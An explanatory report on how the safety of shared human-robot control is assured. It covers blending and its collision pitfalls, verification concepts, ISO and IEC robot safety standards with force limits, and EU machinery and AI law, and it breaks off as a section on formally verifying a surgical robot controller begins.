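# Safety-critical shared control between humans and robots: standards of assurance and the role of formal methods

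## Shared control and the basic terms of safety assurance

In shared control, a person and an automatic controller both determine a robot's action during the same task. The person, called the operator, might be a surgeon guiding a cutting tool mounted on a robot arm or a wheelchair user whose chair corrects the steering. Shared control lies between manual control and full automation. Engineers use it when automation alone is too unreliable for the job and a person alone is too slow or imprecise.

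Many of these systems are safety-critical, meaning that a wrong movement can injure the operator, a patient or a passer-by. Somebody therefore has to show that the system is safe enough before people use it. Engineers developed most of their methods for showing this on machines whose whole controller they could inspect, but in shared control a person is part of the controller.

*Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio et al., 2026), a survey of 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, traces the term "shared control" to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked on computer assistance for operations in space. "Shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, and the survey treats the two terms as interchangeable.

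Researchers still disagree about what counts as shared control. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) requires the person and the robot to act at the same time, which excludes systems that pass control back and forth. It also excludes warning systems, which inform the operator but never act. *Shared Control for Human–Robot Team Interaction* (Musić, 2021) includes any method by which people and partly autonomous machines share responsibility for a task. The broader definition is more useful for safety because things go wrong during the handover of control.

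### Switching, blending and holding the same tool

Every shared-control system needs an arbitration rule, which sets how much authority the operator and the automation each have at a given moment. The simplest rule is switching, in which one party has full control until some event transfers it to the other. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) gives the boundary between two phases of a task as a typical point of transfer. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes how switching can fail in a car. An inattentive driver looks up, wrongly believes that a crash is coming and jerks the wheel, and the controller responds by giving that driver full control.

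Blending combines the two commands into one, usually as a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) · u_operator + α · u_automation

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the automation's share. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that switching is the special case in which α jumps between 0 and 1. Designers choose α in different ways. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues lower α as the two commands diverge, which leaves the operator in charge when the operator and the automation disagree. In *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues raise α as a wheelchair nears an obstacle. The two rules therefore have opposite effects on the automation's share when a disagreement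 occurs close to a wall.

In the third form, which Abbink and colleagues call haptic shared control, the person and the robot hold the same tool or handle, and their forces add. The operator feels what the automation is doing and can give way or push harder. With blending, the operator gets no such feedback unless the designer adds it, and the machine determines the final command. The drawback of physical coupling is that a motor strong enough to stop a slip of the hand can also resist a justified correction.

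Sharing control is different from sharing a space. A worker who assembles parts beside a robot arm running its own program shares only the space, while the operator of a robot in orbit shares only the control. Often a person shares both, as when they guide an arm by hand or ride in a wheelchair they help to steer. Engineers must then show both that the joint command is safe and that contact between machine and body does no harm, because an arm carrying out a sensible joint command can still trap a hand in its elbow joint.

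### Examples from four fields

Abbink and colleagues describe MAKO Surgical's RIO system, which surgeons use to mill bone. The surgeon moves the robotic arm by hand and feels resistance only when the tool begins to leave the region planned before the operation. The older ROBODOC system mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches and can abort. This is supervision, which falls outside their definition of shared control.

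*CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a powered wheelchair that plans its own route and lets the user adjust that route with a joystick. Twenty-one people without impairments drove it along a corridor twice in each of three modes, with eight whiteboards and two inflatable dummies as obstacles. They had 18 collisions under shared control, 27 under manual control and 158 when the chair drove itself. The difference between shared and manual control was not statistically significant, and every participant tried the shared mode last, after practice in the other two. The difference between shared control and full automation is much clearer. The users seem to have corrected the automation's mistakes, whereas the usual picture is of a machine that protects a fallible user.

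In Guler and colleagues' teleoperation system, the operator uses virtual reality to indicate where the robot's gripper should go. The automation computes a pose for grasping the likely target, the software blends it with the operator's pose, and a solver finds joint angles that bring the arm to the blended pose.

To guide an industrial arm by hand, a worker grips a handle near the tool and pushes. A sensor measures the force, and the controller moves the arm in the direction of the push while the motors carry the load. The controller can also cap the speed or keep the arm out of fixed zones. Manufacturers have brought some shared control into car assembly, but few academic papers cover industrial uses. Among 195 papers, Hagenow and colleagues count 9 on industrial uses, compared with 49 on assistive robots and 35 on medical ones.

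### How two safe commands can cause a collision

Suppose a robot is heading straight for a barrier. The operator steers 30 degrees to the left and the automation steers 30 degrees to the right. Either command alone would take the robot safely past the barrier. If the controller blends the two commands with equal weights, the leftward and rightward parts cancel and the robot drives into the barrier.

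Adjusting the weights helps little unless one party's command heavily outweighs the other's. Suppose the barrier is 1.4 metres wide and 2 metres away, and the robot is a point. Either command alone would carry the robot 1.15 metres to the side by the time it reaches the barrier, clearing the edge by 45 centimetres. Blending the commands with weights α and 1 − α moves it only 1.15 × |2α − 1| metres sideways, so it collides for every α from 0.2 to 0.8.

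Averaging the operator's command with the automation's can produce an unsafe command even when both are safe, because the set of safe commands may not be convex. A set is convex if everything between any two of its members also belongs to it, so averaging safe commands is harmless when the set is convex. An obstacle splits the safe commands into those that pass to its left and those that pass to its right, and the average of one from each group can steer into the obstacle. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes the resulting dilemma for the designer. Giving the two commands similar weights risks a crash, weighting the automation heavily overrides an operator whose choice was safe, and weighting the operator heavily amounts to no assistance.

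Trautman proposes considering several possible routes and choosing the combination of operator's route and robot's route that is jointly most probable. In the barrier example, the automation would also consider a route to the left, perhaps slightly worse than its top-ranked route, and would choose it because it matches the operator's.

The 2015 paper contains no experiments, but Ezeh and colleagues later tested a version of the idea on a simulated wheelchair. They analysed data from ten able-bodied participants, who steered with several devices. With a sip-and-puff switch, which the user works by breathing, participants averaged 29 collisions without help, 9.4 with ordinary blending and 5.4 with the probabilistic method. With switches in a headrest, the corresponding figures were 8.6, 1.3 and 2.2, so ordinary blending did slightly better. Blending can therefore make driving much safer on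 average, but it does not guarantee safety. The barrier example shows why checking the operator and the automation separately cannot provide that guarantee. Guler and colleagues accordingly place their safety check after the blend.

### The vocabulary of verification

A guarantee depends on a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must always do or never do. A specification usually contains two kinds of properties. A safety property requires that some event never happens, such as a wheelchair touching a wall. A liveness property requires that some event eventually happens, such as the wheelchair reaching the door. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, these are written □¬collision ("always no collision") and ◇door ("eventually at the door"). A wheelchair with its motors disconnected satisfies the first property but not the second, so a specification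 made only of safety properties is seldom enough.

A finite recording can show that the chair violated its safety property, for example by crashing, but not that it violated its liveness property, because the chair might still arrive after the recording ends. For this reason, engineers often add a deadline, such as "reaches the door within 60 seconds", which strictly speaking makes the requirement a safety property.

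Some requirements are hard to formalize this way. In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) give the example of a rehabilitation robot that must keep a patient upright while letting the patient do as much of the work as possible. The first requirement is easy enough to specify, but it is much less clear how to specify that the robot should not help too much.

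Verification means establishing that a system meets its specification, while validation means establishing that the system and its specification suit the people and setting they are for. Trautman illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. A robot with a guard that ignores any operator command that looks unsafe is in a hallway full of people waiting for a lift. The operator hears that the service lift is coming, expects the crowd to clear, and steers straight ahead. The guard discards the command, and the robot edges sideways and ends up caught between the pedestrians and the lift. Verification would have passed the guard because it met its specification, so only validation could have exposed the mistake.

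Guarantees also depend on assumptions. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove a statement of the form "if the input satisfies A, then the system satisfies G". If the input does not satisfy A, the proof does not establish G. In the barrier example, each party's command is safe if the robot carries it out in full, but blending the commands breaks that assumption for both.

The collisions that remained under the probabilistic method have a similar explanation. In theory the method is as safe as its route planner, but the theory assumes a more accurate planner than the one used. That planner divided the world into grid squares about as large as the clearance the chair needed in tight places, and Ezeh and colleagues attribute the collisions to this imperfect modelling.

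In shared control some of the input comes from a person, so what A requires of that person matters a great deal. A proof that the chair stops before the wall whatever the user does with the joystick requires nothing of the user, but a proof that it stops if the user lets go within one second of an alarm depends on the user hearing the alarm, paying attention and reacting in time. Such assumptions can also become false over time, since people grow less cautious with machines they know well, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues note.

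### Four ways to gain confidence in a system

Kress-Gazit and colleagues sort the available techniques into four approaches, which they list from most to least exhaustive. The less exhaustive approaches tend to be more realistic.

In synthesis, the first of the four approaches, the engineer writes a specification and software constructs a controller that satisfies it. Nobody has to check the design afterwards, but synthesis requires the most computation of the four and the coarsest description of the world. For example, the description might represent a corridor as a few dozen squares and its user as a list of permitted moves.

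Formal verification at design time starts from an existing controller design and shows that a model of the system meets the specification in every case the model allows. In model checking, software explores all of the model's possible states. In theorem proving, a proof derives the specification from axioms and rules, and a computer checks each step; researchers have applied this to the control algorithm of a surgical robot. When a property fails, a model checker can return a counterexample, a specific run that ends in the violation, which the engineer can use to repair the design or the specification.

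Exhaustive checking becomes harder with each detail added to a model, because the number of possible states multiplies. A wheelchair model with 100 positions, 8 headings, 5 speeds and 9 joystick directions has 36,000 states. Adding one pedestrian who can stand in any of the 100 positions raises that to 3.6 million, and a second pedestrian raises it to 360 million. Model checkers have ways of handling large numbers of states, but modellers still have a constant incentive to simplify, and the people in the scene are an obvious thing to simplify.

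Runtime monitoring checks the specification while the robot operates. If the monitor detects a violation, it can trigger a shutdown or a switch to a safe mode. Monitoring covers only the current run, not every possible case, but that run includes the real operator and floor.

Testing can handle the most complex systems but offers no formal guarantee. Much of it takes place in simulation, where engineers can run many scenarios cheaply and measure coverage, the share of relevant situations their tests have reached. A test's value depends heavily on who chose the situations. Abbink and colleagues concede that researchers, themselves included, have often evaluated shared control only on the tasks they designed it for, which hides its limits. Samples are also small. In the survey by Hagenow and colleagues, 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among studies with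 more than two was ten.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that practice requires a combination of techniques because no single one is sufficient. Shared control strengthens their case, because synthesis and design-time proof need an explicit description of what the operator may do, and no model of a "typical" human exists to provide it. Monitoring and testing with real users avoid this problem, but only for the people and moments they include.

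Engineers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a hospital wheelchair, a proof might support the claim that the chair always brakes in time on a dry, level floor. Measurements of the hospital's floors would then have to support the claim that the proof applies there, and trials would have to show that patients understand why the chair sometimes does not move when they direct it to.

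## What robot safety standards and European law require

A manufacturer that sells a robot in Europe must meet general legal safety requirements, and most manufacturers do so by following more detailed technical standards. For instance, European law requires that a fault in a control system must not create a hazard. The standard for industrial robots sets out which stopping functions a robot arm needs and how reliable each must be. Standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

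Machine safety standards form three layers. ISO 12100 describes risk assessment for all machines. ISO 13849 covers one aspect of safety, control systems, across many machines. ISO 10218 applies only to industrial robots, and its rules take precedence where they differ from the general ones.

### From risk assessment to validation

Suppose a worker guides a motorised arm by its handle to fit windscreens into car bodies. The arm's manufacturer first sets the machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines such misuse as use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Reaching around the glass to catch a slipping seal would probably qualify. The manufacturer then lists the hazards, such as a hand crushed between the arm and the car, and estimates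 each risk from the severity and probability of the injury. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it and repeats the assessment, because an added guard or sensor can create new hazards.

The Regulation sets the order in which manufacturers must address hazards. They must first design the hazard out, for example by choosing motors too weak to break a finger. Where that is impossible, they add protective measures, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the arm. Warnings, training and protective equipment come last, for any remaining risk. In shared control, operator skill that comes from training belongs to this last group, so a manufacturer may not rely on trained operators to avoid a hazard that it could have guarded against.

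Many protective measures depend on the control system. Engineers call these safety functions, meaning that their failure would raise the risk of injury. For each one, the designer specifies what triggers it, what the robot must then do, how fast, and how reliably.

The last step is validation, in which engineers analyse the design and test it, for instance by unplugging a sensor to see whether the arm stops. The word has a narrower meaning in ISO 13849 than in the previous section. Here it means checking the safety function against its written requirements, so a function can pass even if those requirements omit a hazard.

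### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

ISO 13849 grades the required reliability of a safety function from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. The designer determines the level by judging how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid harm once the danger appears. Level a applies when the injury would be slight, exposure is rare and people have a good chance of avoiding harm. When the injury would be serious and exposure is frequent, the required level is d if avoiding harm is possible and e if it is hardly possible.

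The third question requires a judgement about the worker. The worker with the windscreen is exposed all day, and a crushed hand is a serious injury, so the choice between d and e depends on whether the worker could pull the hand away in time. The answer changes the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs) instead of letters. The two scales can be matched by their rates of dangerous failures, meaning those that leave the safety function unable to act.

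| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

SIL 4 is stricter still and has no counterpart in ISO 13849.

To show that a design reaches its required performance level, the engineer combines four inputs: how long each component lasts on average before it fails dangerously, what share of faults the system detects itself, how likely one event is to disable several parts at once, and how the parts are arranged. A common arrangement, category 3, tolerates any single fault. For example, two processors might each read the arm's joint sensors and cut motor power when their results disagree.

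Suppose a protective stop has 5 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, in the middle of performance level d. The manufacturer has sold 1,000 robots, and each runs 2,000 hours a year, roughly one shift per working day.

5 ÷ 10,000,000 hours = 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour

1,000 robots × 2,000 hours = 2,000,000 robot-hours per year

2,000,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 1 failure per year

About one robot in the fleet therefore loses its protective stop each year. This can lead to an injury only if somebody needs the stop before a technician or the robot's own diagnostics find the fault. Level d as a whole allows between 0.2 and 2 such failures a year in this fleet. These figures are for one safety function, and a robot has many.

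### Why the failure rate leaves out a wrong algorithm

The inputs to this calculation describe relays, sensors and processors, which break at random times. Software does not wear out, but a faulty algorithm is present from the first day in every robot that runs it, and it gives the wrong answer whenever the triggering situation arises. Engineers call this a systematic failure.

Suppose the safety function in all 1,000 robots checks the operator's command and the automation's command separately, finds each one safe, and lets the robot carry out their average. That average can drive the robot straight into an obstacle, as in the barrier example. If the two parties steer to opposite sides of an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the fleet meets the situation 200 times a year. The second processor runs the same check, so it doesn't catch the error. The calculated rate is 5 failures per 10 million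 hours whether the check is faulty or correct.

ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 address systematic failures by prescribing how engineers should specify, write, review and test the software, with stricter measures at higher levels. Engineers do not calculate a failure rate for the algorithm. "Performance level d" therefore combines a calculated failure rate for the hardware with a judgement that the software team worked carefully enough.

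The operator's mistakes are missing from the number too. They enter earlier, when the designer decides how severe, frequent and avoidable the harm is.

### ISO 10218:2025 and its safety functions

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer. Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that turns an arm into a working installation. Nelson Shea (2025) notes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that Part 2 also applies to factories that buy an arm and set it up themselves. She led the ISO working group on industrial robots and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. Most of the group's 160 experts came from industry, including manufacturers, integrators and users, so the standard largely reflects what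 the industry considers achievable.

The 2011 edition required just a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the ISO committee member Matthias Umbreit describes a second change. The old edition demanded level d with a category 3 arrangement for safety functions across the board. The new Part 2 lists the functions one by one in an annex and gives each a default level. Four of them show the pattern:

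| Safety function | Required? | Effect | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Always | Stops all hazardous functions | c, or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Always | Stops the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | d, or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Under certain conditions | Triggers a protective stop | d, or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Always | Holds the speed to a set limit of at most 250 mm per second | d, or SIL 2 |

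A designer can accept the default or depart from it by doing a more comprehensive risk assessment, with more paperwork. The emergency stop has the lowest default of the four. Someone has to notice the danger and reach the button in time, so the Machinery Regulation treats emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards.

The new Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. Class I covers very weak robots that can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard, and their control functions usually need only level b. All other industrial robots, the great majority, are in Class II and must meet the usual higher requirements. According to ANSI's overview, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, Part 1 includes a test for measuring the maximum force of a Class I robot, so manufacturers cannot simply declare that a robot is weak enough.

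### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

For years manufacturers sold "collaborative robots", light arms that work beside people without a fence. The 2025 edition drops that term and refers to collaborative applications, because nobody can tell from the arm alone whether it is safe to work beside. According to Nelson Shea, an application includes the tool on the end of the arm, the workpiece, the task program and the intended use. Replacing a foam brush with a knife therefore creates a different application, even though the robot is the same.

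The new edition takes its rules for such applications from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, and provides for three methods. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops to keep a minimum distance from people. In power and force limiting, contact may happen, but it must be too weak to cause injury. Hand-guided control is the only method that is shared control by definition, because the person helps to determine the robot's movement.

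ISO/TS 15066 specifies a sequence for hand guiding. The robot comes to a monitored stop before the worker enters its area. The worker then takes hold of a guiding device near the tool, and the arm follows the hand only after the worker presses an enabling switch. Letting go of the switch triggers a protective stop. In the common three-position design, squeezing hard also stops the arm, because a startled person may clench a fist instead of letting go. During guiding, a separate safety function monitors the arm's speed against a limit set by the risk assessment. The worker must also be able to see the arm's movement and the hazards it could create.

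This arrangement assumes that a worker whose other hand is caught will let go of the switch or squeeze it, which is the kind of assumption about the operator discussed in the previous section. Level d for the enabling function covers the switch, the wiring and the processors that cut the power, but not how often the worker will respond this way.

### How the contact limits work

Umbreit distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table, and the person cannot get away. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to move. Part 2 limits both pressure and force. Contact with a sharp or narrow surface reaches the pressure limit first, while contact with a broad or padded surface reaches the force limit first.

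ISO/TS 15066 limits the force on a clamped hand to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object. The limit is the same for the chest but only 65 newtons for the face. Most limits double for transient contact, but those for the head do not. Researchers at the University of Mainz obtained the pressure limits by pressing a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recording when the pressure became painful. The limits thus mark the onset of pain, well short of serious injury, but a frail patient may bruise or fracture at lower loads than the healthy adults tested.

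Integrators cannot set a force limit directly for a moving arm, so they convert it into a speed. The specification treats the body part as a mass attached to a spring. At the moment of contact the robot and the body part have kinetic energy relative to each other, and in the worst case the spring absorbs all of it:

½ μ v² = F² / (2k), and therefore v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part and v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to it. μ combines the masses of the body part and the robot, with 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot. The specification takes m_robot to be the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts.

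A robot arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective mass of 12 kilograms. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, so under the transient limit of 280 newtons the arm may approach it at up to 1.35 metres per second. A chest is softer, at 25 newtons per millimetre, but its effective mass is 40 kilograms and it cannot recoil as easily, so the same arm may approach it at only 0.58 metres per second. The integrator therefore has to predict which body part the robot is likely to hit, based on the layout of the workplace and the habits of the people in it.

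For hand guiding, the limits matter mainly away from the handle, where contact with the arm is unintended.

### Surgical, rehabilitation and service robots

ISO 10218 covers only one of the four examples in the previous section, the industrial arm that a worker guides by hand. ISO (2025) excludes from Part 2 medical and healthcare uses, aids for physically impaired people, robots that carry people, and service robots to which the public has access. ANSI also lists tele-operated manipulators as excluded from Part 1, so Part 1 does not cover many arms that an operator steers from a distance. Designers of excluded robots may still use the principles of ISO 10218.

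Surgical robots come under IEC 80601-2-77, and rehabilitation robots, such as a powered frame that moves a stroke patient's arm, come under IEC 80601-2-78. Both add to IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, which requires that a device remain safe when any single fault occurs. It also requires manufacturers to protect "essential performance", the clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Stopping nearly always makes a factory arm safer, but it may not make a surgical arm safer when an instrument is inside the patient, and a rehabilitation robot that lets go may drop the person it was holding up. Powered wheelchairs have a separate series, ISO 7176.

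ISO 13482 is the main standard for robots that help people outside factories and hospitals. The 2014 edition covers "personal care robots", and work on its successor began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The new edition covers service robots in general, for both private and commercial use, but excludes industrial and medical uses. Its draft includes conditions for physical contact between people and robots and more material on the reliability of control systems. ISO listed the final draft as in the approval phase in June 2026, so the 2014 edition was still current then.

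Industrial robots that balance on legs or wheels have so far had no standard of their own. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving about, ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that need active control to stay upright. The usual protective stop also does not work for these robots, because cutting the power, which makes a fixed arm stand still, may make a two-legged robot fall on somebody.

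ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap. According to ISO, it was a committee draft in June 2026, an early stage with several rounds of comment and voting still to come. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, dates the start to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would cover a self-balancing robot that shares its steering with an operator but not the same robot under pure remote control.

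### What formal proof counts for

A formal proof that a safety function's software is correct could provide some of the assurance that failure rates do not. How much such a proof counts towards compliance depends on the standard.

Part 3 of IEC 61508, on software, contains tables of techniques with a grade for each SIL. "HR" means highly recommended, and an engineer who leaves out such a technique must document the reasons and agree them with the safety assessor. "R" means recommended, with less weight. A dash means that the table recommends neither for nor against the technique. In the 2010 edition, the table for software verification includes these rows:

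| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |
| Static analysis (examining the code without running it) | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Dynamic analysis and testing | R | HR | HR | HR |

Formal methods for writing the software's safety requirements have the same grades as formal proof. Formal verification of individual software modules has no recommendation at SIL 1 or 2 and only an "R" (recommended) at SIL 3 and 4.

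Most of the robot functions above need level d, or SIL 2. At that level, formal proof is optional, but engineers need a good reason to omit testing. The tables don't specify how much testing a proof can replace, so a team that has proved its stopping function correct for every joystick input must still test it or persuade its assessor, case by case, that some tests are redundant. A proof also doesn't improve the calculated failure rate, which concerns hardware. A company with a limited budget therefore has little incentive to use formal proof.

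Aviation gives developers more credit for using formal methods. DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, sets more verification objectives when the consequences of failure are worse. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers meet many of those objectives by formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. Airbus has replaced some unit tests, which exercise one small piece of code at a time, with proofs.

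To earn this credit, developers must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and a sound method, which means one that never reports a property as true when it might be false. They must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis. If they analyse the source code, they must show that the compiled program preserves the proven properties. They must still run some tests on the real hardware, because a proof about the code cannot show that the code and the processor work together.

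A robotics standard could adopt similar rules, but for shared control the hard part would be justifying the assumptions. Engineers can justify an assumption about a compiler by studying the compiler, but they would need evidence about operators to justify assuming that an operator reacts within one second.

### Learned components in safety functions

These standards are even harder to apply to software that learns its behaviour from data, because it has no written algorithm to check against a specification. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 mentions artificial intelligence only for correcting faults in a running system, and recommends against that use from SIL 2 upwards. The standard has no rules for a neural network that recognises people.

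ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts such cases along two dimensions. The first is the role of the component, which may carry out part of a safety function, help engineers develop one, affect safety only indirectly, or have no effect on safety because the designer has isolated it. The second is how well existing methods can deal with the technology. For Class I, engineers can apply existing safety standards as they are. For Class II, those standards are not sufficient on their own, but engineers can identify additional methods to make up for what they lack. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

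Suppose a robot arm uses a neural network to predict which part the worker is reaching for, while a conventional speed limiter checks every command. The network affects safety only indirectly, for example by causing the limiter to act more often. If the arm instead relies solely on a neural network to detect a hand and trigger a stop, the network carries out a safety function and needs far stronger evidence that it is reliable. A designer can therefore considerably reduce the evidence required by changing how the system is arranged, without improving the network.

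TR 5469 is a report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. The first part sets requirements, and the other two give guidance and worked examples.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It is directly binding in every member state, as EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains, whereas each state had to turn the directive into national law. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, points out that there is no transition period, so manufacturers sell machines under the old directive until 19 January and must switch the next day. The Commission listed the new ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, which lapses little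 more than four months later.

The Regulation's rules on control systems set three separate requirements that a performance level tends to combine. A hazardous situation must not result from a fault in the hardware or logic, an error in the logic (which would include the faulty check in the 1,000 robots above), or a reasonably foreseeable human error during operation. A manufacturer that can show only a low rate of hardware failure has therefore addressed part of the first requirement and neither of the other two.

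Several other provisions affect shared control, although lawmakers wrote most of them with simpler machines in mind. The movement of a control device must be consistent with its effect. Blending can make this rule hard to meet, because the operator may push a lever left while the automation's share of the command moves the machine right. Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy must, where relevant, communicate comprehensibly to operators what they are going to do and why. They must also stay within their defined task and movement space and be correctable at all times.

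Manufacturers of most machines, including industrial robots, assess conformity themselves, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that a third party must assess. Four are traditional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. For that machinery, the third party assesses only those systems.

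"Self-evolving" can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep learning after they are sold. A neural network whose training ended in the factory would not count, so its manufacturer could assess it without a third party. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for a broader reading that includes systems that evolved during training and show the results in operation. Most learned safety components would then need third-party assessment. Intertek sells such assessments and so has a commercial interest in this reading, but its argument has merit because a frozen network is as hard to inspect as one that is still learning, although the frozen network does stay the same after the test.

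Whether a component needs third-party assessment depends on its role. A network that detects hands and stops the robot arm may well need it, but a network that predicts which part the worker wants does not if a conventional function keeps the arm safe.

Surgical robots and powered wheelchairs come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation instead. If a medical device is also a machine, its manufacturer must also meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical ones.

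### Machinery and the AI Act after 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places strict duties on suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, control of training data, record-keeping and human oversight. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires third-party assessment. For machinery, this mainly covers the two machine-learning categories. A manufacturer of a learned hand detector would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the machinery law.

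*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, removed that double duty. It moved machinery from one list in the AI Act, where the high-risk duties apply directly, to another, where almost none of them do. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for these requirements exist, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. Medical devices stay on the first list, so the high-risk duties still apply directly to a surgical robot with a learned safety component.

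The European Parliament approved the change in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its *AI Act* (2026) gives the reason as "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety". *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, says a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for the AI component and another for the whole machine. The aim is to rearrange the duties without abolishing them, but EUROGIP adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

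Trade unions fear that the duties will be weakened in the process. industriAll Europe, a federation of unions in mining, manufacturing and energy, calls the outcome a "major regulatory gap" and attributes it to industrial lobbying. It says negotiators on the Machinery Regulation had already cut the categories for third-party assessment from 25 to six. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, written by leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation and published in Social Europe, warns that the safeguards may remain unsettled until August 2028. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record to help the driver or a safety representative find out what went wrong.

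The dates weaken part of this objection. The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties for every other kind of product to 2 August 2028, so the duties would have applied to machinery on that same day had it stayed on the first list. But machinery lost certainty, because its manufacturers and workers have only an instruction to the Commission to write rules, while the other products have a finished legal text and a fixed date. If the Commission is late or writes weaker rules, the protections for machinery will be worse than those for other products.

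Some duties will still apply in the interval. From January 2027 the Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment of self-evolving safety components, and it requires self-evolving systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. The forklift's decision might therefore be recorded, depending again on how authorities interpret "self-evolving". But the data are only for demonstrating conformity to a national authority that requests them, so the driver in the unions' example would still have no right to see them. The duties still missing include quality management, monitoring of products after sale and reporting of serious incidents, which the Commission has to carry over from the AI Act.

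The unions also object to the amendment's new definition of a safety component, which directly affects shared control. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. The preamble adds that systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance do not fulfil a safety function. A manufacturer could describe almost any shared controller as user assistance. But if a malfunction of the controller could cause a robot arm to crush a hand, the controller could still qualify, because the second criterion covers dangerous failures whatever purpose the manufacturer declares.

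## Proving at design time that a shared controller is safe

Formal verification at design time can find the errors in a control algorithm that a calculated failure rate leaves out. But in shared control, the model has to include the operator, and nobody has equations that predict what an operator will do.

In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) showed that one version of a surgical robot's controller could let a scalpel slip out of the permitted region. They then redesigned the controller and proved that, in their model, the scalpel stays inside that region however the surgeon pushes.

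### A robot that holds the surgeon's tool

Surgeons can reach tumours on the nerves for hearing and balance, at the base of the skull, through an opening in the bone about 4 centimetres wide. A slip there can damage the brain or other nerves, so engineers at Johns Hopkins University built an experimental robot to prevent slips. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) describes how it combines a neurosurgical robot arm with a system that tracks positions and software that displays the patient's scans.

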